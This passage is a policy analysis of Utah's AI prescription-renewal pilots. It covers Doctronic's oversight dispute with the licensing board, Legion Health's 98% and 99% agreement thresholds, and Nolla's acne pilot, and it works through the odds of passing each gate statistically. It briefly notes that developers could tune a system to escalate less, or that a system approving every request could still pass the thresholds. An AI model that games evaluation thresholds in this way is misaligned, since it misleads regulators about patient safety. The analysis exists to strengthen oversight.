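Zach Boyd, the Office's director, attended the board's meeting in March. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), several members objected that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, and some questioned some of the drugs on the list. Members also asked whether physicians could keep their patients out of the programme. Boyd said they could not, because the service was offered directly to consumers and the choice was the patient's. The board's chair,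 Alan Smith, said he was afraid that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension pending further discussion. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, in which somebody checks for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and adjusts the dose if necessary (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals before launch.

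The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office refused the next day. They wrote that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that many of their suggestions had led to changes. The Department of Commerce, which houses both agencies, did not immediately answer when KUER asked what those experts had concluded overall. The department told KUER that the board's concerns appeared to rest on misperceptions and that state law had not required the department to consult the board. The two agencies also said the board should have produced its letter in a public meeting.

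The reason for the refusal was sound in April, but it applies only to phase one, and the state will need a different answer to the board once physicians stop approving every renewal. The board had objected to the whole agreement, and a central aim of the agreement is to end physician review before prescriptions are issued. Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, with a physician overseeing every prescription in the first phase and physicians involved throughout. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, still described physicians as approving every renewal.

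Perrone also reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. The state consulted outside clinicians before launch, which partly makes up for the lack of doctors, but advisers who comment once have less influence than members who attend every month. In their refusal, the two agencies invited the licensing board to review agreement rates and escalation figures, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. Doctronic had already promised largely the same review of figures in its proposal. By August, according to Fierce Healthcare, Boyd's office had gone further and set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

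### Should the system have to see the patient's health record?

The board's argument depends on what information is available to a reviewer. Doctronic's system has the patient's answers and a record of filled prescriptions, but it may not have test results. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three rules on access to the patient's electronic health record.

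| Option | What would happen on the patient's first or second visit |
|---|---|
| A: required | The system could renew only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment |
| B: encouraged | Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment, and would record the reason if the patient declined |
| C: no change | The pilot would continue without a new condition |

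The Office recommended option B. It argued that option A would add little safety, because the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most and physicians still review every renewal in phase one. It also pointed out that many ordinary renewals take place without a full record, and it expected the pilot to produce useful evidence, including the reasons patients give for refusing to share their records.

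The first argument conflicts with other parts of the memorandum. The Office states that the formulary excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, yet the signed list includes metformin for diabetes, lisinopril for blood pressure and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The Office also names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs, and mentions thyroid tests among the benefits of a full record. It proposes that patients on some blood thinners should have current laboratory values on file before each renewal. Phase one provides further evidence against the argument, because physicians most often objected to the system's recommendations for lack of information such as a laboratory result.

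Physician review in phase one doesn't fill this gap either, because the physician reads the same conversation and has no record to compare it with.

The Office argues against option A mainly on grounds of access. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and it expects a compulsory rule to affect rural residents and people between doctors most. But under option A, a patient without an available record could still accept the free appointment. The rule would exclude only patients who refused both choices or could not manage an appointment. The Office does not estimate how many people that would be, which is needed to judge whether option A was too restrictive.

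Option B also has a weakness for patients like Ruth. If nobody has told her about the high potassium result from the earlier example, she may see no need to share her record and decline. The state would record her reason, and her renewal would go ahead. The Office lists "absence of perceived clinical need" among the reasons it expects to collect, and a patient who doesn't know about a dangerous result is especially likely to give that reason.

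### Is every refill an occasion for reassessment?

The Office's best reply to the board is its comparison with hurried renewals in ordinary care, where the reassessment the board describes may also be missing. The board's letter sets out how physicians should handle refills but contains no evidence of how often they do, or of how much harm results when they do not.

However, an expiring prescription can lead to a reassessment even when the clinician who approves the refill does not make one. Stanford scholar Michelle Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that physicians use the expiry to bring patients in for a visit, where they can also check other health problems and offer preventive care. If Ruth can always renew online in a few minutes, nobody has that reason to call her in. An audit of her renewals would not reveal the lost visits, because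 each renewal could be correct.

The agreement partly addresses this problem by limiting how many times each medicine can be renewed before the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth. The limit depends on the drug and the accepted standard of care, but the agreement gives no number. A limit of three 90-day renewals would bring Ruth to a clinician within about nine months, while a limit of eight would allow almost two years. Publishing the limit for each drug would let the board judge whether the system replaces reassessment or only makes it less frequent.

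The state also has to weigh the harm to people who stop taking their medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal service can help only some of these people. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem, including cases where patients cannot afford the medicine. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and her co-authors list side effects, cost and complicated drug schedules among the causes that automated renewal cannot fix on its own, according to the university's *Paper*.

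Option B is defensible while physicians check every renewal, especially if the Office uses the period to learn how many patients decline and why. The case for option A is much stronger in phase two, when a missing test result could lead directly to a dispensed drug. The rule could also differ by medicine, since an allergy tablet and a blood thinner require different information.

### The drug that Utah removed

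The Office applied some of this reasoning to individual drugs. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah later listed "one drug removed from formulary" among the pilot's improvements. The state did not name the drug, but it was almost certainly flecainide, the only one proposed by name for removal in the memorandum of 6 May.

Flecainide is an antiarrhythmic, a drug that treats irregular heartbeats. It can also cause dangerous heart rhythms, particularly in people with damaged hearts, so a patient who has developed heart disease since the original prescription may have to stop taking it. The memorandum's only explanation for the proposal is a reference to concerns about antiarrhythmics that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. The Office's source is an April news report about the medical board's emails.

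The outside experts who reviewed the formulary before launch had left flecainide on it. The board members found a problem that this first review had missed or judged acceptable, and they found it by reading the drug list, without any patient data.

Reports differ on how many drugs the state removed. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had dropped two, without naming them. Fierce Healthcare gave a total of 191 in August, one fewer than the 192 in the signed formulary. The Office had recommended removing antiarrhythmics more broadly, so a second removal is possible, but the state's slides mention only one.

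The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also proposed new rules for drugs that would stay:

- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, new interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures. Any positive answer would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that.
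- The system could not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone. Long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

Adopting these rules means accepting much of the board's argument about the drugs they cover, because they require a recent test or a meeting with a physician before a renewal. They also make errors easier to count, since an auditor can check whether a blood test was on file without guessing what another physician would have done. The state's slides mention only a "clarification of process on certain drugs", so it is unclear whether Doctronic adopted every proposed rule.

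### Who answers for a mistake

In the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello writes that patients face real barriers to renewing prescriptions and that the experiment deserves analysis rather than dismissal. She is concerned about accountability because a physician who signs a prescription normally answers for it, whereas the responsibility of a company behind an AI system is unsettled. She told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not resolved the question, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to.

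Doctronic replied that it has a malpractice policy for its AI system. Such insurance helps an injured patient only if the company is legally liable, and Doctronic tried to avoid liability in its terms of service. Besides the malpractice disclaimer, the terms denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that neither provision apply to AI renewals. State officials later told the licensing board that updates to the terms would clarify liability. This addresses the contractual part of Mello's criticism, but a court would still have to decide what standard of care applies to an AI system.

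The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Boyd on 13 May in support of a suspension. It added that an injured patient needs records to show what information the system had and what it recommended. Doctronic has to keep logs but need not give patients a medical record, so a lawyer could probably obtain the evidence during a lawsuit, but a patient deciding whether to sue might have very little of it.

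### Whether physician review is real

Public Citizen worried mainly that automation bias and pressure to work quickly would turn physician supervision into routine approval. It asked for documents showing when clinicians intervene and when they override or reject the system's output. The state does not appear to have given the letter a direct public reply.

In phase one, physicians questioned 9% of the renewals that the system recommended, so they were not approving everything automatically. But the figure doesn't show how many they should have questioned. To test how well physicians catch dangerous renewals, Doctronic could add a few invented requests with known dangers to the real ones and count how many the physicians stop. A reviewer who missed half of them would provide poor protection, even if the agreement rate were high.

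Daniel Aaron, who teaches law at the University of Utah and has a medical degree, told KUER that flaws in Doctronic's data collection could harm patients and leave the state with unreliable evidence. He wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it. Mello had objected in March that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. The state has since released summary figures and told the licensing board that an independent evaluation has begun. Neither the state's slides nor Fierce Healthcare's August report described the evaluation as finished, and its results do not appear to be public.

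### Whether the pilot will spread beyond renewals

Mello also warned Marketplace about scope creep, in which an approved use gradually expands into others. She considered most of the drugs in the pilot low risk, so she was mainly concerned about what Utah might allow next.

In March, Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic was working on expanding to other states. He said some prescriptions besides renewals were also low risk and could follow a protocol, such as drugs for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections. Prescribing these drugs would require the system to judge a new illness, as the cases in the company's urgent-care study did. He later told Fierce Healthcare that the company hoped to add injectable drugs once the system had proved safe and effective.

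The agreement offers some protection by barring Doctronic from using the waiver for services outside its proposal. However, the Office's director can approve amendments to that proposal, and the agreement does not specify any evidence required before approval. Treating each new task as a new pilot, starting again with pre-issuance review, would add further protection.

### The federal objection

Gerke and her co-authors raise a legal objection that no change to the pilot could settle. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, they think the software may be a medical device, which would normally need FDA authorisation before use, even in a pilot. They also point out that federal law requires refills to be authorised by a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke takes to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI systems to prescribe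 under certain conditions, which suggests that its sponsors also see a need to change the law.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires it to follow federal law and obtain any federal permits it needs. This leaves the legal risk with the company and doesn't settle what federal law requires. In phase one, the company can argue that a licensed physician authorises each renewal. That argument becomes much weaker once the physician reads the case only after the renewal, or not at all.

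Gerke's clinical objection concerns drugs whose dose has to suit the individual patient. Doctronic's system is barred from changing doses, but it can still renew a dose that has become wrong. For example, a patient whose thyroid function has changed could receive another 90 days of levothyroxine at the same dose. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that Gerke and her co-authors also see possible benefits in carefully defined settings, particularly for patients who struggle to keep taking long-term medicines.

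### What prompted each change

| Change | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|
| Flecainide removed; new rules proposed for other higher-risk drugs | Public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards |
| Stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care | Criticism that the system lacked access to full records |
| Clearer liability terms | The Office's review of Doctronic's terms, after Mello and the medical board had raised liability |
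| Third-party validation of data; independent evaluation | No stated reason; Mello had criticised the lack of independent evaluation in March |
| Joint working group with the medical board | The board's complaint that nobody had consulted it |

The evidence of outside influence is clearest for the first two rows, because the Office refers to the critics in its memorandum. For liability and evaluation, the order of events suggests outside influence, but the state may already have been planning the changes.

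The table lists no reported patient injuries, so the reporting system has not yet handled the kind of event it exists to catch. Utah does not know how quickly Doctronic would report a serious injury, or whether the company would then search for other patients with the same problem. The agreement does not require that search or a review of the injured patient's earlier renewals, although American cervical screening laboratories have a comparable duty after a serious finding.

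The board's objections also affected how Utah approves other companies. HealthDay reports that Nolla Health, whose AI system began prescribing acne treatments in October, was the first company to meet the licensing board before receiving approval. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

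## Legion Health: what the 98% and 99% agreement thresholds can show

Utah signed its second prescription agreement in mid-March 2026, about a month before the licensing board asked it to suspend the first, with Doctronic. The new agreement lets Legion Health, a San Francisco company that runs a virtual psychiatric clinic, use its AI chatbot to renew antidepressants and similar drugs for 12 months. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, it sets numerical thresholds. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion then moves to monthly random sampling and audits triggered by incidents.

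Nobody has yet tried to pass either threshold. Legion was due to start in April, but Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported on 2 December that the company had not yet launched and planned to do so by the end of the year. Without results, we can judge the thresholds only by working out which systems would pass them.

The delay may also leave Legion little time to finish both reviewed phases. Utah counts Doctronic's 12 months from the signing of its agreement. If it treats Legion the same way, a December launch would leave about three months, and Legion would need more than 400 requests a month to finish without an extension.

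### Stable patients on lower-risk drugs

The chatbot may only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. Hart counts 15 permitted drugs in The Verge's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*. They include the antidepressants fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft) and venlafaxine, as well as buspirone and hydroxyzine, which treat anxiety. According to TechRepublic, the agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam), sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium and valproate. It also excludes any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring to be renewed safely.

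That last exclusion should raise the agreement rate. Doctronic's reviewers asked for laboratory results, and Legion's should have less reason to, so a 98% threshold may be easier to reach than Doctronic's 91% suggests.

Patients must also be stable, with no recent change of drug or dose and no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. They must check in with a healthcare provider every ten refills or six months, whichever comes first. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that they need an existing treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. If so, the many people who get antidepressants from a family doctor could not use the service.

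These limits make the pilot safer but weaken the case for it. State officials justify the pilot partly by the shortage of mental health care, which they say leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that the service would probably not help the people who most need care, because its users already have a psychiatrist. He thought most psychiatrists would refill a stable patient's prescription for free and without an appointment, whereas Legion plans to charge $19 a month. If patients gain only a little convenience, only a small risk of a dangerous renewal is acceptable.

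### The signs that force escalation

The system must hand a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, or a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a human review.

Owen, a hypothetical 34-year-old patient, has taken sertraline for two years. If he tells the chatbot that he has never felt better, sleeps three hours a night and has just put his savings into a friend's restaurant, the system should escalate. These are possible signs of mania, which antidepressants can trigger or worsen in people with bipolar disorder. But if the chatbot only asks whether he has any problems or side effects, he will truthfully say no.

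Kious pointed out that a psychiatrist also notices how patients present themselves and what they leave out. He also thought a chatbot might make it easier for patients to change their answers until they got the result they wanted. Owen could admit to suicidal thoughts, see that the chatbot was sending him to a clinician, and start again with a different answer. A reviewer who read only the second conversation would agree with the renewal. The reviewer would see the change if the system logged abandoned attempts and included them in the review.

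Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, told Hart that the process does not rely on any single self-reported answer. *Legion Health*, the founders' description of their product on Y Combinator's site, says that the safety review also draws on the patient's chart. However, Constantin reports that Legion's nearly 10,000 patients so far have been in Texas. Many people in Utah may therefore arrive without a Legion chart, and the system would rely mainly on what they typed and the label they photographed.

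It also matters how quickly a clinician acts on an escalation. According to the state's summary, the system will escalate immediately, but TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, a case escalated on Friday evening might not reach the queue until the end of Wednesday, and a clinician would still have to open it. That is far too slow for a patient with suicidal thoughts. The agreement rate would not reflect the delay, because the system would have been right to escalate.

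### What counts as agreement?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives both thresholds in its summary of the agreement but doesn't define what counts as a physician agreeing with the system. A physician might approve Owen's renewal but want someone to phone him within a week, or might refuse to decide without more information. Doctronic's physicians counted a refusal to decide as a disagreement. If Legion's reviewers left such cases out until the information arrived, the same system would score higher.

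The summary also leaves open whether escalated cases count. It applies the first threshold to "requests", which suggests that they do. But in its answers to common questions about the refill pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a physician in the first phase reviews each refill the AI recommends, which suggests a count of approvals alone. The choice could decide the result, as two invented systems show:

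| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 150 | 200 |
| False approvals | 4 | 0 |
| Requests escalated | 100 | 50 |
| Needless escalations | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement on all 250 requests | 98.4% (passes) | 98.0% (fails) |
| Agreement on approvals only | 97.3% (fails) | 100% (passes) |

System B never approves a request it should have stopped, but it fails the threshold if needless escalations count as disagreements. Its developers could then pass by making it escalate less often. The Office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing this. That is a good reason to apply the threshold only to approvals and report needless escalations separately. Legion's monthly reports must already separate accepted renewals from denied ones.

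What the agreement rates show also depends on who the reviewers are. The state's summary requires a licensed physician, while TechRepublic describes a Utah-licensed clinician, which could include a nurse practitioner. Neither mentions a reviewer from outside the company. Legion has a strong interest in meeting the thresholds because, as its founders write on the Y Combinator page, the authorisation will let them cut the cost of clinical labour. The Office says it verifies companies' key figures, starting with safety.

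### The odds of passing each gate

The first gate requires agreement in more than 98% of 250 cases, so it allows at most four disagreements. The second requires agreement in more than 99% of 1,000 cases, so it allows at most nine.

Chance plays a large part in results this close to the limit. Suppose that a system has a true disagreement rate p, the rate physicians would find if they reviewed an endless supply of similar requests. If each request has the same chance of a disagreement, regardless of the others, the chance of passing the first gate is:

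P(pass) = sum, for k = 0 to 4, of C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 requests produce a disagreement. The formula adds the chances of zero through four disagreements. For the second gate, the sum runs to nine and 1,000 replaces 250.

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first gate | Passes the second gate | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
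| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |

The last column assumes that Legion does not change the system between the gates.

The first gate is fairly weak. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% falls short of the required agreement rate of more than 98%, but it would pass almost half the time. The second gate would almost certainly stop it, but only after pharmacies had received the prescriptions. On average, physicians would object to about 20 of the next 1,000 decisions, and any false approvals among them would already have taken effect.

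A stricter limit would not solve this with so few cases. If the first gate allowed only one disagreement, a system with a 2% disagreement rate would pass about 4% of the time, but a very good system, with a 0.5% rate, would fail more than a third of the time. The only way to reliably reject poor systems and pass good ones is to review more requests before issuance, which would take more physician time and delay faster renewals for patients.

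Legion could also pass a gate without showing that its true agreement rate meets the threshold. Four disagreements in 250 give an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Legion would need no more than one disagreement to show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 2%. At the second gate, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6% after nine disagreements in 1,000, and Legion would need four or fewer to show that it is below 1%.

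### Second attempts and failure after launch

The figures above assume one attempt at each gate. If Legion could start a fresh batch of 250 after each failure, a system with a 2% disagreement rate would pass within three attempts about 82% of the time, and one with a 3% rate about 34% of the time. Under the Office's general guidance, missing a benchmark stops a company from advancing and does not merely extend the timeline. That guidance sounds stricter than unlimited attempts, but it doesn't specify what would let the company try again. A sensible rule would require Legion to find and correct the cause, then begin a new count that excludes the old cases.

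Failure at the second gate is more urgent because the system is already sending renewals to pharmacies. Once physicians record a tenth disagreement, the system cannot pass. With a true disagreement rate of 3%, that would happen after about 333 cases on average. If Legion calculated the result only at the end, the remaining 667 or so patients would use a system that had already failed. The state's summary doesn't say whether the tenth disagreement would bring back review before issuance. It should, and physicians would also have to read the cases promptly to keep the count current.

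### Rare errors and easy patients

An error that affects one request in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 cases, and a 29% chance of not appearing in all 1,250. If it does appear, it will probably account for only one of the permitted disagreements. For example, if the system fails to recognise mania when a patient describes it cheerfully, as Owen does, physicians could find the error once in the first phase, record it and still pass the system.

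Because the patients are carefully selected to be stable, a program could pass both gates without catching any of the patients it was supposed to stop. If physicians would stop only 1% of these patients' requests, a program that approved every request would disagree with them 1% of the time. It would pass the first gate 89% of the time and both gates 41% of the time.

Nobody knows what percentage of requests from Legion's patients a physician would stop. It was about a quarter for Doctronic's patients, but Legion's rules exclude many of the patients and drugs that would give a physician a reason to object. The agreement thresholds therefore need a second measure beside them, the share of requests physicians would have stopped that the system also stopped. A program that approved everything would score zero on this measure, although the results would be imprecise because there are so few such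 requests.

### Doctronic's figures against Legion's threshold

Neither of Doctronic's published agreement rates would pass Legion's first gate. The 91% rate, based on a single physician's review, would mean about 22 disagreements in 250. Crediting a second physician's approval as well raises the rate to 97%, which would still mean seven or eight. The comparison is rough because Doctronic's system renews a much wider range of drugs and both rates cover only recommended renewals.

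Physicians might also fail the first gate in Legion's pilot. Two physicians reviewing Doctronic's recommended renewals would have agreed at most 94% of the time. If a physician took the AI system's place in Legion's pilot and matched the reviewer 94% of the time, they would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

Psychiatrists may agree more often about stable patients on these 15 drugs, in which case 98% could be a fair standard. If they don't, a system could pass only by matching its particular reviewers' habits, or because those reviewers accepted recommendations they would not have made on their own. Legion could measure psychiatrists' agreement before launch by having two of them judge the same 250 requests independently. If they agreed on 95%, a result of 99% for the AI system would be a reason to check how the reviewers were making their decisions.

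### What monthly sampling would find

After 1,250 requests, physicians would review only a random monthly sample, which Hart estimates at about 5–10% of requests. Public Citizen objects that staged designs like this make human review episodic when it should be continuous. How much this matters depends on the type of failure.

If Legion handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians review 10% of them, an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has about a 10% chance of appearing in any month's sample and about a 70% chance of appearing at least once in a year. With a 5% sample, the chance over a year falls to about 45%. About 12 patients a year would receive a renewal with this error. The 10% sample would include only about one of them on average, and the reviewer would still have to notice the error.

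Sampling is better at detecting a general decline in the system's performance, perhaps after an update. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 1% of decisions, and Legion investigates whenever a month's sample of 100 contains four or more disagreements. If the true rate rose to 5%, this rule would trigger an investigation in the first month about 74% of the time. If it rose only to 2%, the chance would be about 14%. If it stayed at 1%, there would be a false alarm in about 2% of months. The state's summary includes no such trigger for the sampling phase and no agreement rate that the system must maintain.

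Incident-driven audits depend on somebody linking the harm to the renewal, and in psychiatry that link is easy to miss. When a patient with depression becomes suicidal, the doctor may attribute this to a relapse and never ask who last renewed the prescription. Legion could instead review every renewal that precedes a psychiatric admission, a suicide attempt or a pregnancy, whether or not anybody suspects a mistake. It would need to ask patients about these events or obtain hospital records, because it often wouldn't hear of them otherwise.

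### Trivial and dangerous disagreements

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, so Legion's thresholds can favour the more dangerous of two systems. In the next invented example, both systems handle 250 requests, and all of them count towards the threshold.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Needless escalations | 6 | 0 |
| Approvals that overlooked a mild side effect | 0 | 1 |
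| Approvals despite signs of mania or suicidal thoughts | 0 | 3 |
| Agreement rate | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Result at the first gate | Fails | Passes |
| Severity-weighted score | 6 | 80 |

System C has inconvenienced six people, while System D might have cost someone their life, but only System D passes.

Severity weighting scores each disagreement by the harm it could cause. The last row uses one point for a needless escalation, five for an overlooked mild side effect and 25 for a missed sign of mania or suicidal thoughts. A gate could then set a maximum score alongside the minimum agreement rate.

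The weights are debatable, because they make 25 needless escalations count as much as one missed case of suicidal thoughts, and many psychiatrists would find that absurd. But a plain agreement rate also assigns weights, by counting every disagreement equally. Writing down unequal weights before the pilot starts would at least let other people challenge them.

Reviewers would also have to grade each disagreement consistently, and even needless escalations can sometimes harm patients. Stopping venlafaxine suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and anxiety within days. If the system escalates a healthy patient's refill request on the day she takes her last capsule, and nobody answers until the following week, she could become ill. The grade for a needless escalation should therefore depend on the drug and the length of the delay.

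Doctronic already grades its disagreements by risk. Grading helps officials understand them, but it affects whether the system advances only if the gate includes a limit on serious disagreements.

A separate limit on false approvals is simpler than a weighted score. Legion's gate could allow four disagreements in total but no approval of a patient who showed one of the listed warning signs. Utah has since used a similar rule for Nolla Health's acne service, which must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no hard stops, the conditions that require the system to block or escalate a case. Nolla's rule could be stricter about dangerous errors than Legion's 98% threshold, even with a lower agreement requirement, because good performance on easy cases cannot make up for a missed hard stop.

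Even a limit of zero would give weak protection if few patients showed a warning sign. If only ten of the first 250 did, a system that misses a fifth of such patients would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. Legion could also test the system on invented conversations in which patients mention mania, pregnancy or suicidal thoughts in different ways. If the system caught all of 300 such cases, its miss rate on such cases would probably be below 1%. Real patients may be vaguer or less honest than the invented ones, so the test would add to the evidence from live cases but couldn't replace it.

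### The American College of Physicians' objection

In a letter to Utah's licensing board on 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement between an AI system and reviewing physicians does not by itself show that the system is safe to work alone with all kinds of patients and prescriptions. The letter was about Doctronic, but its main argument applies equally to Legion.

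The letter asks for evaluations that look beyond agreement to missed clinical problems, medication errors, wrong approvals and wrong refusals. In psychiatry, agreement also leaves out an important problem, treatment that has gone on too long. Kious told Hart that automated refills could add to what he called an epidemic of over-treatment. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, said that some patients benefit from reducing or stopping their drugs. An unnecessary renewal counts as an agreement if the reviewer would also have renewed the drug out of habit.

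The letter also asks whether a system has worse effects on historically underserved groups. An overall agreement rate can hide such effects. If 25 of the first 250 requests came from patients who used the service in Spanish, and all four permitted disagreements were among those 25, the system would pass with 98.4% agreement despite a 16% disagreement rate on the Spanish-language requests.

The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any system makes renewal decisions on its own, and asks the licensing board to oppose the change until such evidence exists. It also sees the objections from Doctronic's reviewers as a reason to keep physicians involved.

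Utah's best reply is that it does not rely on agreement thresholds alone. The state's agreement with Legion restricts the drugs and patients, lists the signs that trigger escalation and requires reports of complaints and adverse outcomes. Pharmacists can question a renewal, and the state can stop the pilot. Utah can also argue that collecting direct evidence about independent AI renewals requires allowing a limited number, under close observation, without a physician approving each one first. Legion's second phase would provide 1,000 such cases. Ordinary refills have not met the College's standard either.

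This is a good defence of the second phase if physicians read the cases quickly and Legion has met a separate limit on false approvals. It is a much weaker defence of the third. By then, Utah could have collected most of the evidence the College wants, but neither of Legion's thresholds requires it. A system could reach 99% agreement without anyone knowing whether its patients relapsed more often, stayed on unnecessary drugs or ran out of tablets less often.

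If more people sign up than the pilot can take at first, Legion could admit people from its waiting list in random order and compare those using the chatbot with those still waiting. A few hundred people in each group might be enough to show whether the service reduces missed doses. Suicide attempts and hospital admissions are too rare among stable patients for a comparison of that size to detect a moderate increase, so Utah would have to keep following patients after the reviewed phases ended.

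## Utah's later pilots and the proposals to license clinical AI in stages

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilots, while Doctronic's was still in its first phase and Legion Health's had not yet launched. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments, August AI's system renews existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's system plans exercises for pelvic floor problems. Two hospital groups, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, signed agreements that prepare for later tests. Nolla's pilot gives AI the most autonomy, because its system can start a drug that no clinician has prescribed.

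*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that each company must meet performance benchmarks and get approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy before clinicians reduce their checks.

| | Nolla Health | August AI | Expect Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade mild to moderate acne; start or renew creams and gels | Renew long-term drugs for stable adults | Assign a diagnosis; draft home exercises |
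| First phase | Two physicians check every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy | A physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy | Physical therapists check the plans |
| Later phases | Weekly retrospective review of every case, then a monthly sample of at least 10% | Retrospective review | Less review, with written approval |
| Agreement threshold | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | No figure in the state's or the law firm's summary | No figure in either summary |
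| Status in early November | Prescribing since 5 October | Authorised | Authorised |

### Nolla's two conditions

A Nolla patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The system grades the acne on a standard scale from clear to severe and chooses among eight topical medicines, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It is not allowed to prescribe tablets. Its hard stops include pregnancy, breastfeeding, age under 18 and a severity score above 3.5. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists a weakened immune system.

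HealthDay reports that the first phase covers 100 patients and the second another 400. It mentions only one physician reviewing the early prescriptions, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the better source, requires approval from two independent physicians. The Office also expects agreement to hold "across hundreds of cases" before Nolla applies to advance, which is hard to reconcile with a first phase of 100 patients. The number of cases matters because, with only 100, a system whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time still has about an 18% chance of meeting the 95% threshold.

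A second reviewer makes the agreement rate harder to define. Suppose each physician accepts 96 of the first 100 prescriptions, but they object to different ones. Nolla passes if each physician's rate is scored separately, but fails if a prescription counts only when both physicians accept it, because agreement is then 92%. The Office's summary doesn't specify which method applies.

Having two physicians judge every case could also provide a direct measure of how often physicians disagree with each other across the whole set of cases, which the Doctronic results lack. Each physician would have to decide without seeing the other's answer.

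The hard-stop condition works only if the information it relies on is accurate. A rule about age is easy to check, but the rule about severity depends on the system's own score. If the system grades a severe case at 3.2, the hard stop never triggers and the log looks normal. Physicians would find the mistake only by grading the photographs themselves, and they would be even less likely to catch an undisclosed pregnancy.

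Nolla's rules for handling failures improve on Doctronic's. Nolla must notify the state within 24 hours of a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure. Such a notice pauses independent prescribing and returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement contains neither rule. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not list a falling agreement rate among Nolla's triggers. If the monthly sample showed agreement falling from 97% to 90% with no serious injury, the state would have to decide whether to intervene.

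### What changes when the system starts a drug

A renewal system works from a clinician's diagnosis and a drug the patient has already taken. It mainly has to detect what has changed, and it can check the request against a pill bottle and a pharmacy record. A system that starts treatment has no earlier prescription to check against, and it has to determine what the patient has, how serious it is, whether a drug is suitable and which one to use.

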